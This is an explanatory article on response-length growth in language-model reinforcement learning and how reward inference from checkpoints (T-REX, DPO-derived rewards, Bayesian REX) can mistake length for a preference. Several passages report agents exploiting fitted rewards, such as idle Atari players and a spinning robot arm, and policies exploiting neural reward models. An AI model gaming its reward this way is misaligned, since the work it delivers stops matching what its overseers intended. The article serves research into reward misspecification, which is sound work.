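# Response length growth in language-model reinforcement learning, and why a reward inferred from checkpoints can mistake it for a preference

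## How models are trained with rewards and how an observer infers a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an update rule makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. The responses often grow longer during training. An observer who sees only this behaviour, and who assumes that training makes the model better at satisfying its preferences, could conclude that the model prefers longer responses. That may be right for some training runs, but in others the responses lengthen for reasons unrelated to a preference, and the two cases can look the same to the observer.

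The most discussed example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that average response length rose steadily over 10,400 training steps. Over the same run, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) compares the finished model with the model it was trained from on 500 competition problems. The average length of correct responses grew from 621 characters to 4,965, and that of incorrect responses from 1,039 to 8,206. Part of the increase among incorrect responses may be a selection effect, since the trained model solved most of the problems that the earlier model got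 wrong, so its remaining errors were probably on harder problems.

Such growth is common but not universal. In *IterSynth* (2026), which trained a search agent, the average response grew from about 1,425 tokens to between 1,560 and 1,580 by roughly step 45, then stayed flat while accuracy kept improving. *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) reported that responses became shorter. With one of its three prompts, the models' average lengths started between about 230 and 720 tokens, and most ended below 300.

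### Tokens, policies and checkpoints

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes. It may be a whole word or a piece of one: Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which can be a single token or the pair "learn" and "-ing". The model writes one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

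$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $m$ is the response length, which is the number of tokens the model generates for a prompt, including any reasoning it writes before the answer, and $y_{<j}$ is the tokens before token $j$. The policy $\pi$ is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

A response stops when the model produces a special end token or reaches a cap set by the trainers. Its length therefore depends on the probability of the end token at each position, not on a separate length setting in the model, and small changes in that probability have large effects. If the probability were the same at every position, which is unrealistic, the average response would be 500 tokens long at 1 in 500 and 1,000 tokens long at 1 in 1,000. Anything in training that changes token probabilities can therefore change length, even unintentionally.

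A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training. A training run produces a sequence of checkpoints, each with its own policy, and the observer uses this sequence as evidence.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network. People look at two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The trainers then fit a reward model to these choices and use its scores to train the policy. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry rule, an old model of choice between pairs. If $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ are the rewards of two responses, the probability that a judge prefers B to A is

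$$P(B \succ A \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,B) - r(x,A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same rule by assigning each item a latent strength. The probability that B wins is B's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, and an item's reward is the logarithm of its strength. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

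The rule uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a given prompt would not change any prediction. Zeng and colleagues note that the data do not, in general, identify a single reward function. A fitted reward can rank a long response above a short one for the same prompt, but its absolute level carries no information.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model used in RLHF with a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term and kept the RLHF objective. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was also trained with RLVR. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags, and neither measured length. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks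 because they had seen policies learn to exploit them.

### What training does to the policy

Trainers often add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the old one's. The training objective is then the average reward minus $\lambda$ times this divergence, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (Many papers write $\beta$ for it.) The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

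$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The new policy is the old one with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger $\lambda$ weakens the reward's effect and keeps the new policy closer to the old one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula round. If two policies stand in this relation, the reward follows from them:

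$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses to that prompt. For example, if the probability of a short response falls from 2% to 1% between two checkpoints while that of a long one rises from 1% to 4%, the odds of the long response relative to the short one increase by a factor of eight. The formula therefore assigns the long response a reward that is higher by $\lambda \log 8$, or about $2.1\lambda$.

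Most of an observer's risk of error comes from this step. The calculation works for any two policies that give every response a nonzero probability, whatever made the second differ from the first. Because it assumes that reward caused the whole change, it returns a reward that favours length even if responses lengthened because of a quirk in the update rule.

The formula also describes an optimum, which actual runs don't reach. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the penalty's strength at 0.001, while the reward was about one point higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. With these values, the optimal policy would put practically all its probability on correct answers. DeepSeek also replaced the earlier policy in the penalty with the latest one every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its recent versions but didn't stop a gradual drift in length from adding up over the whole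 run.

### Watching a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour. In the standard version, the observer watches an expert, assumes the expert acts nearly optimally, and looks for a reward function that would make this behaviour optimal. The answer is never unique. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

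*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) replaces the expert with someone still learning. In its example, Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches Alice learn a traditional board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob cannot ask about the rules, but he can see which habits Alice drops and which she takes up. The observer assumes that the learner has a reward function and that, over the period observed, the learner's later behaviour scores higher on that reward than its earlier behaviour.

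An observer given both can learn more from a learner than from an expert, because the learner's discarded mistakes show what to avoid. Jacq and colleagues proved that two consecutive policies are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal policy as the true one, provided the observer knows how the environment works and the learner follows a particular update. That update resembles the KL formula above, but it favours randomness in general rather than staying near the old policy. In a small grid world, the learner's second policy scored 0.72, while the observer, trained on the recovered reward, reached the maximum of 5.68. When the observer had only samples of behaviour and the learners used other algorithms, it beat most of them but scored 3.65 against 3.99 for one that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. All the learners in the grid were moving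 towards the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when behaviour also changes for some other reason.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) loosened these conditions on the grounds that real learners do not improve at every step. It assumes only that the learner adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward, and it writes the reward as a weighted sum of features. The method looks for the weights that best account for the observed adjustments. If response length is one of the features, the sign of its weight indicates whether the inferred reward favors longer responses. However, the method still attributes every systematic adjustment to reward, so it can give length a positive weight even when responses grew for another reason.

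Even when the learner behaves as assumed, an observer may not be able to infer its full reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose average shortfall from the best fixed behaviour shrinks to zero. An observer can identify the best action for such a learner, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the alternatives. The observer can infer more if the learner chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward, and those estimates converge on the truth. This matters for language models because an observer may want to know how many extra tokens a correct answer is worth, which can't be determined just from knowing which response is best.

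DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows why assuming that later checkpoints are better is not enough to identify the reward, even when the assumption is true. Its later checkpoints did better on what the reward measured, but they also wrote longer responses. Methods such as T-REX, which fits a reward to a ranking of behaviours, use the order of the checkpoints, and that order fits "prefers correct answers" and "prefers long answers" about equally well. An observer who cannot check the mathematics can see length much more easily than correctness.

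### Five readings of "it wants longer outputs"

The sentence can mean, or hide, several different states of affairs. They differ in what would have to change for the growth to stop.

| Reading | What happens | What would stop the growth |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for length | Longer responses score higher even when they are no better | Scoring that ignores length |
| Length helps earn another reward | Longer responses are more often correct, and correctness scores | Tasks on which extra length brings no gain |
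| The loss lengthens responses | The arithmetic of the update favours length although the reward does not | A different loss with the same reward |
| The run's settings allow or force growth | A higher cap or a different prompt changes how much the model writes | Constant settings |
| The trained model pursues length | Length has become an aim of the model itself | None of these for certain |

The clearest case of a reward for length is one that trainers add deliberately. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to improve reasoning by rewarding longer responses directly. Length grew substantially, but accuracy stayed roughly flat. An observer who inferred a reward for length from that run would have been correct. A reward model can also reward length by accident if it has a length bias, meaning that it favours longer responses more than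 their quality warrants. DeepSeek guarded against this when building the helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, by keeping the chosen and rejected responses at comparable lengths across the training data.

Guo and colleagues argue that R1-Zero's responses grew longer because length was useful. The model learned to check its work and try alternatives, which takes more tokens. If they are right, a preference for length in the inferred reward would be spurious, meaning that it is absent from the learner's true reward. The error would do little harm on the checkpoints already observed, where length and correctness rise together. It would matter once someone used the inferred reward to train a model further, past the point where more tokens help.

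Liu and colleagues dispute part of that account. They attribute some of the growth to GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, because its usual loss penalizes each token of a wrong answer less as the answer gets longer. Usefulness and the loss can both lengthen answers in the same run, and the length curve alone does not show how much each contributes.

Training settings, such as the cap on response length, are easy to overlook because they appear in neither the reward nor the loss. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that both length and accuracy then jumped. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, a response that hits the cap before giving an answer receives no reward, even if its reasoning was sound. A low cap therefore acts as an unstated penalty on length, and raising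 the cap lifts that penalty. Some projects raise it on a schedule, as DeepScaleR did from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000. But responses don't necessarily grow to reach a high cap. In two other projects in the survey, with caps of about 24,000 and 16,000 tokens, responses settled near 9,000 and 5,000.

The prompt is another setting that affects response length. In the transit study, one model's responses grew during training from about 900 tokens to between 1,400 and 1,600 under a prompt that encouraged deliberation, but shrank from about 1,700 to between 600 and 800 under one that favoured concision. An observer who saw only one of these runs would have inferred a preference for longer or shorter responses, depending on the run.

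### The reward in training and the goal of the trained model

The claim that the trained model itself pursues length is about the result of training, while the other readings are about what caused that result. This claim needs separate evidence because a reward and a goal are different things. The reward is a number that a program outside the model computes during training. When training ends, the program stops scoring responses, but the model keeps writing them at about the same length. The model's parameters remain, shaped by updates that made the tokens of high-scoring responses more probable.

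Those updates act on everything a high-scoring response contained. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness, and the correct answers happen to be long. Training could produce a model that aims for correctness and writes as much as the problem needs, one with a fixed habit of checking everything twice, or, conceivably, one that pursues length for its own sake. All three might earn the same reward on the training problems. Conversely, rewarding length may produce a model that adds examples and caveats but has no internal representation of length as a goal.

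Papers on inferring rewards from learning agents tend to overlook this gap. Ramponi and colleagues call the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers a representation of the expert's "intention", and Jacq and colleagues describe a learner as "motivated by" its reward function. This wording is harmless for an agent that maximises a reward by definition, but for a language model it adds a psychological claim that the mathematics does not support. The reward that Rafailov and colleagues derive from a pair of policies exists for almost any pair, including a model and a randomly perturbed copy of it, so its existence does not show that a model has acquired a goal.

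To tell whether a model pursues length or reward, an observer needs situations in which longer responses do not earn more reward. Guo and colleagues provide a little evidence of this kind for DeepSeek-R1, which uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, though it still sometimes reasons at excessive length about easy questions. A model that pursued length for its own sake would probably not be brief on easy problems. The remaining excess looks more like a habit that the training reward did little to discourage, but a weak preference for length would also produce it.

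## Fitting a reward to the order of the checkpoints

The best-known method for fitting a reward to an ordered sequence of behaviours is T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games, but it carries over to language models with few changes.

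### How T-REX infers a reward

T-REX begins with trajectories ranked from worst to best. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, such as a single game from start to finish. The method uses only the ranking and each trajectory's sequence of states, which in a video game are the images on the screen. It does not need the scores or the player's actions.

A neural network assigns each state $s$ a reward $\hat r(s)$, and the reward of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum over its states. T-REX then applies the Bradley-Terry rule to these sums. The probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than trajectory $\tau_i$ is

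$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}$$

For each pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks higher, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Training the network to reduce the average loss yields rewards whose sums reproduce the ranking as well as possible.

The last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a new agent trains on the fitted reward instead of the true one. Because the network can score states that appear in no demonstration, the new agent can do better than the best demonstration. It did so in seven of the eight Atari games that Brown and colleagues tried. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and the new agent averaged 221.

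The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which is a problem in standard inverse reinforcement learning. This reward gives each trajectory in a pair a 50% probability of ranking above the other, so it cannot explain the ranking.

For a language model, a trajectory is a response and each token is a step. The state is the prompt plus the text so far. An observer who assumes that training improves the model ranks a response from a later checkpoint above a response to the same prompt from an earlier one. (Some methods use no ranking and model the learner's parameter updates instead, as Ramponi and colleagues and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) do.)

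### Ranking by training time alone

T-REX normally needs someone to rank the trajectories. Brown and colleagues also tested whether it could instead use the order in which a learner produced them. In the MuJoCo physics simulator, they trained three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, to move forward as fast as possible without falling. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps over 500 training steps, and recorded one trajectory from each checkpoint.

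They then kept only the worst of these trajectories, between 9 and 40 depending on the task, to leave room for improvement. They fitted the reward once with the true ranking and once with the timestamps. The table gives the average distance travelled.

| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX with true ranking | T-REX with time ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
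| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

With time rankings, the new robot went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. Results varied widely in some settings. The average of 154.7 has a standard deviation of 57, and the average of 5.6 for Ant has one of 5.9. The single failure also occurred with the true ranking, so the timestamps were not its only cause.

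This is good evidence that the order of checkpoints can carry information about a reward, but it doesn't tell us about length because every trajectory in the experiment had exactly 1,000 steps. The researchers also used the true scores to choose which trajectories to include, and they added a standard penalty on joint forces to the fitted reward, although that penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

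### A constant reward for every token

T-REX scores a response by adding up the rewards of its tokens, and language-model responses differ in length. If the network gives every token the same positive reward $c$, a response of $m$ tokens scores $cm$, so longer responses always rank above shorter ones, regardless of content. The Bradley-Terry rule cancels a constant added to every response's score, but not one added to every token's reward, because longer responses include it more times.

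A network can produce this reward with only a positive constant in its final layer, without using any features of the text. If responses from later checkpoints are usually longer, that constant reduces the loss.

Suppose, for example, that the trainers reward only correct answers. Mean response length is 200 tokens at an early checkpoint and 300 at a late one, with a standard deviation of 50 at both. Accuracy rises from 40% to 50%. The observer repeatedly draws one response from each checkpoint and labels the late checkpoint's response as better.

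The difference in length averages 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of $50\sqrt{2}$, or about 71. If the lengths follow a normal distribution, the late response is longer in about 92% of pairs. Correctness matches the labels much less closely:

- In 30% of pairs (0.5 × 0.6), the late response is right and the early one wrong, which agrees with the label.
- In 20% of pairs (0.5 × 0.4), the early response is right and the late one wrong, which contradicts it.
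- In the other 50%, both are right or both are wrong, so correctness cannot separate them.

Suppose the fitted reward is a weighted sum of length and correctness, and the two are independent within each checkpoint. The best weight on length is then the difference in mean length between the checkpoints divided by the variance of length within a checkpoint, which is 100/2,500, or 0.04 per token. The best weight on a correct answer is $\log(0.30/0.20)$, or about 0.41. A correct answer therefore adds about as much to the fitted reward as ten extra tokens. A wrong answer of 311 tokens would outrank a right one of 300, although the true reward does not depend on length.

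The fit comes out this way because length predicts the order of the checkpoints much better than correctness does. Random guessing gives an average loss of 0.69, correctness alone gives 0.68, and length alone gives about 0.19. The fitted weight on correctness has the right sign, but its size relative to the weight on length is badly wrong.

Reinforcement learning on this reward would make the error worse. A thousand tokens of filler would add 40 points, about a hundred times what a correct answer adds, so the highest-scoring policy would write until it reached the cap. Only an experiment with real checkpoints can show how close an actual model would come to doing this.

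Comparing averages instead of single responses would not solve the problem. With thousands of responses from each checkpoint, average accuracy would match the order of the checkpoints almost every time, and length would no longer be the more reliable signal. But average length would match the order just as often, so the observer would have no basis for choosing between them.

The size of the error depends on how fast accuracy and length change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on its competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If we pair a response from the start of that run with one from the end and treat the outcomes as independent, only the later response would be right in about 66% of pairs, and only the earlier one in just 3%. To an observer who could check the answers, correctness would strongly predict which response came later. The risk of mistaking length for a preference is greater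 between neighbouring checkpoints, or late in a run, when accuracy has nearly stopped rising but length has not.

### Training on segments of equal length

T-REX is partly protected against rewarding length because, to enlarge its training set, it usually compares segments of equal length instead of whole trajectories. Brown and colleagues used segments of 50 steps for the robots and 50 to 100 steps for most of the Atari games. If every step earns a constant $c$, two 50-step segments each earn $50c$, and the constant cancels. With a language model, the observer could compare 50-token excerpts from early and late responses, so that a constant reward per token would not reduce the loss.

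Because the constant cancels, the data cannot determine its value. The value matters once someone trains a new agent on the reward, since episodes can then differ in length again. A positive constant encourages the agent to continue, and a negative one encourages it to stop. In the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the fitted rewards through the logistic function before training the new agent, to control their scale. The function's output is always positive, so every additional step increased the total reward.

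Features that accompany long responses can also act as proxies for length. Suppose an early checkpoint writes a phrase such as "let me check" once per 100 tokens and a late checkpoint writes it once per 50. A 50-token excerpt then contains the phrase 0.5 times on average if it comes from the early checkpoint and once if it comes from the late one, so the fit gives the phrase a positive reward. Over whole responses, the phrase is rewarded twice in an early response of 200 tokens, six times in a late one of 300, and sixty times in a response of 3,000 tokens at the late checkpoint's rate. The total reward grows with length even though the fit compared only excerpts of equal length.

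The way T-REX chooses segments could also make the fitted reward favor length. For most of the Atari games, the segment from the better trajectory could start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing segments at random, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress. In a language model, the same rule would pair text from far into the responses of later checkpoints with text from nearer the start of responses from earlier checkpoints. The fitted reward could then favor whatever is typical of the later parts of a response, which a model can reach only by writing more.

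Testing the fitted reward on unseen pairs can fail to catch such errors, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted rewards to 52,326 ranked pairs in each of three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The rankings came from the true reward, so they contained no confusion between time and quality. On unseen pairs, the fitted rewards scored the better trajectory higher between 93% and 98% of the time.

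| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success when trained on the fitted reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the fitted reward scored the failing agent above the successful one, so poor optimisation did not cause the failure. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the reward network's inputs also included the angles and speeds of the joints, which happened to correlate with the ranking. When Tien and colleagues removed these irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly. An observer of a language model can't easily remove length in the same way, because the tokens that make up a good argument also determine how long it is.

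### Longer games without better play

In several of the Atari experiments, the fitted reward increased with length in this way. The clearest case is Pong, a table-tennis game that ends when one side reaches 21 points. The demonstrations all came from losing players, who trailed by 15.6 points on average and by 6 in the best case. Brown and colleagues found that the fitted reward gave higher values to longer games without a significant win or loss. This happened even though they used true rankings and segments of equal length.

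Pong's scoring may explain this. Among losing players, better ones take longer to lose, since a 21–0 defeat lasts 21 points and a 21–15 defeat lasts 36. Games therefore get longer with skill until the players are evenly matched, then get shorter, because a 21–0 win also lasts only 21 points. None of the demonstrations was a win, so the data did not show this reversal.

The new agent's score did not reveal the error either, because the agent lost by only 2 points on average, better than any demonstration. Preferring long games worked reasonably well for a poor player and would have misled only a player good enough to win. The same could be true of a preference for longer reasoning.

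*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) examined the problem directly, using a method called Bayesian REX. The method uses the same pairwise rule as T-REX but samples many rewards that fit the ranking instead of choosing one, and it sums each reward over whole trajectories. The researchers used it to evaluate four checkpoints of an agent learning Beam Rider, a shooting game. From the first checkpoint to the last, the average score rose from 481 to 2,587, and the average game grew from 1,373 steps to 2,965.

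After noticing this correlation, they tested a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, this policy scores zero but survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its predicted reward averaged 102.5 per game, against 57.6 for the best checkpoint. Its predicted reward per step was only about a nineteenth of that checkpoint's, but its game lasted 34 times as long.

Sampling many rewards offered a way to detect the mistake, because the idle player's predicted reward varied widely across the samples. Its fifth percentile was −1,557, while even the weakest checkpoint's was 7.9. The fifth percentile was less useful in Breakout, where the idle player's was 1.0, slightly above the weakest checkpoint's 0.5. A policy that played well, with an average score of 401, had a fifth percentile of −370, so anyone relying on this figure would have rejected the good player before the idle one.

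Fitted rewards can still contain much more than a bonus for length. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, a variant of T-REX that makes its own rankings. D-REX imitates a demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the imitation, and ranks the noisier attempts lower. To check that D-REX was not simply rewarding agents for staying alive, the researchers trained other agents on a reward of +1 for every step.

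| Game | Best demonstration | +1 for every step | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 59 | 69 | 95 |
| Enduro | 134 | 0 | 248 |
| Pong | 14 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 1 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 624 | 1,123 |

D-REX did better than a reward for game length in every game except Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, a player can prolong the game indefinitely by doing nothing, and agents rewarded for length learned almost nothing. But agents trained on the same reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. In games like these three, an observer could not tell from a new agent's good performance whether the fitted reward had captured the aim of the game or only its duration.

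### What an observer can recover in theory

Brown, Goo and Niekum also explain mathematically why rankings help. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as correctness, length and politeness. Each ranked pair rules out every set of weights that would put the pair in the wrong order. If the pairs were random, each would rule out about half of the remaining wrong weights, so seven pairs would rule out about 99% of all the wrong weights. Twelve ranked trajectories provide 66 pairs.

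Pairs of checkpoints from a single run are not random. If average length rises at every checkpoint, a reward that puts all its weight on length orders every pair correctly. More checkpoints from the same run would add pairs but would not rule out that reward.

The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues on learners whose average shortfall shrinks to zero apply to any method, not only to T-REX. The observer can identify the best action by predicting that whatever the learner did last is best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is then at most one point more than the learner's own. But the observer cannot always recover the reward's values. If a learner always takes action A, its behaviour fits a reward of 1 for A and 0 for everything else, but it fits equally well a reward that is the same for every action. The observer cannot tell these two rewards apart however long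 it watches, so its error never shrinks for at least one of them.

An inferred reward can contain a spurious preference for length and still satisfy the guarantee. Suppose a run settles on correct answers of about 300 tokens. The observer can conclude that a correct 300-token answer is among the best responses. That conclusion holds whether the true reward values a correct 100-token answer just as highly or not at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that identifying the best action might not be very useful in practice, where people may want a reward that also leads to good behaviour in other environments.

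Their stronger result covers learners whose choice probabilities rise exponentially with estimated reward, and it converts action frequencies into rewards. If the learner takes one action three times as often as another, the difference in reward is $(\log 3)/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how closely the learner's choices follow its estimates. But their error bound applies only once the learner has taken every action at least once, and it weakens as the rarest action becomes rarer. A language model can't meet that condition because it has far more possible responses than anyone could sample. An observer who can read the model's probabilities directly avoids this problem, but still has to assume that reward alone determined them.

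Even correct rankings do not guarantee a sensible T-REX reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, construct a small counterexample with three actions, of which only the first has any value. There are four demonstrators:

- One always takes the first action.
- Two take the second action almost always, say 99% of the time, and the first action otherwise.
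- One always takes the third action.

The data contain three comparisons, each of which correctly ranks another demonstrator above the one that takes the third action. T-REX must fit non-negative rewards that add up to one. Giving more reward to the second action improves the fit to two comparisons, while giving more to the first improves the fit to only one. The best fit therefore gives the second action all the reward and the best action none. Every T-REX solution for these data does this, so an agent trained on one would always take the wrong action.

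The counterexample works only because its data never compare the best demonstrator with the two mediocre ones. If we add those two comparisons, the same calculation gives all the reward to the best action. T-REX as Brown and colleagues used it draws pairs from the whole ranking, so it would normally include them. The counterexample is still relevant to checkpoints because it shows that the fit depends on which comparisons the data contain and how many there are of each kind. In a run where length and accuracy rise together, few comparisons rank a short, correct response above a long, wrong one, and those are the comparisons that would expose a false preference for length.

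### Breaking the link with length

T-REX can work despite some errors in the ranking. When Brown and colleagues swapped trajectories in the Hopper ranking, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs. They also asked online workers to judge pairs of Atari videos. The workers' majority choices agreed with the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It succeeded at Beam Rider with labels that were 63% accurate, but failed completely at Enduro with labels that were 59% accurate.

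In the example with 200 and 300 tokens, the late response is the correct one in 30 of every 50 pairs where correctness differs. The order of the checkpoints therefore labels correctness with 60% accuracy, close to the worst of the human labels. An observer can make up for these random errors by collecting more responses, but that does not correct for length, because the late response tends to be longer whether or not it is correct.

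Adding data in which longer episodes are not always better does help. In the D-REX experiments, the fitted reward often gave agents a small amount for staying alive, and some sat at the start screen collecting it. Brown and colleagues added four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps and ranked them below everything else, which encouraged the agents to play. The Bayesian REX experiments made the same kind of correction in Breakout. Before the correction, the idle player's average predicted reward was 41.2, against 13.9 for the best checkpoint. After the researchers added one ranked game from the idle player and one from the good player, the idle player's prediction fell to −5.0 and the best checkpoint's rose to 26.3.

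The equivalent for a language model would be to pad responses with filler and rank the padded versions below the originals. If the observer in the invented example adds one such pair for every pair of checkpoint responses, with matching length differences, the weight on length falls to nearly zero and the weight on correctness hardly changes.

This remedy requires knowledge that the order of the checkpoints does not provide, such as that doing nothing is bad play or that filler adds nothing to an answer. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their idle recordings build some knowledge of the task into the reward. If the trainers had in fact rewarded length, ranking the padded responses last would give the wrong result, so an observer trying to find out whether length matters cannot use this remedy without assuming that it doesn't.

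Further training runs could provide the missing contrast without that assumption. In the transit study, responses grew under one prompt and shrank under another. If two such runs used the same reward and accuracy improved in both, a reward for length would put the checkpoints in the wrong order for the run with shrinking responses, while a reward for correctness would order both runs correctly. The observer could also compare only responses of matched total length, although features that accompany length might remain.

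Kim and colleagues propose a method that uses an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of a ranking of demonstrators. The method keeps every reward consistent with those limits. Such a limit could exclude a pure reward for length. Suppose the cap is 10,000 tokens and we scale rewards to run from 0 to 1. Under a reward for length alone, a checkpoint that writes 300 tokens falls short of the maximum by 0.97, while under a reward for correctness, a checkpoint with 50% accuracy falls short by only 0.5. An observer who knew that the shortfall was at most 0.6 could rule out the length reward. However, the limit is hard to know. Kim and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune.

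## How length bias in reward models lengthens responses

RLHF can unintentionally reward length. People choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often, so a reward model trained on their choices scores long responses higher, and a policy trained on those scores writes longer responses from one checkpoint to the next. The first two steps are well supported, at least for some reward models. The last step is common but does not always follow.

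### How length gets into the reward

The bias towards longer responses in preference data is usually small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the responses people chose were slightly longer on average than those they rejected, but that length alone could not separate the two groups. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined response pairs from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human ratings, and found that the chosen response was longer in 59.78% of pairs.

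Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a response that wins 60% of the time has a reward about 0.4 points higher than its competitor's. If the longer response won at that rate and was always 200 tokens longer, a reward of 0.002 per token would fully explain that win rate.

A reward model can fit the data better by rewarding length because length accompanies qualities that people value. A response that covers every part of a question tends to be longer than one that skips a part. The data record only which response won, so they do not show whether the extra information or the extra length made the difference. Hu et al. (2025) found in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects the verdicts of language models used as judges through the amount of information a response contains. But a reward model needs the prompt to tell whether that information is relevant, while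 it can detect length from the response alone.

To test how much the prompt mattered, Cai and colleagues trained six ordinary reward models, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. If the scores had depended on how well a response answered its prompt, accuracy should have fallen to about 50%. It stayed between 56% and 65%, roughly the same as with the right prompts, and the models picked the same response as before in at least 85% of pairs. Their scores also rose almost linearly with response length.

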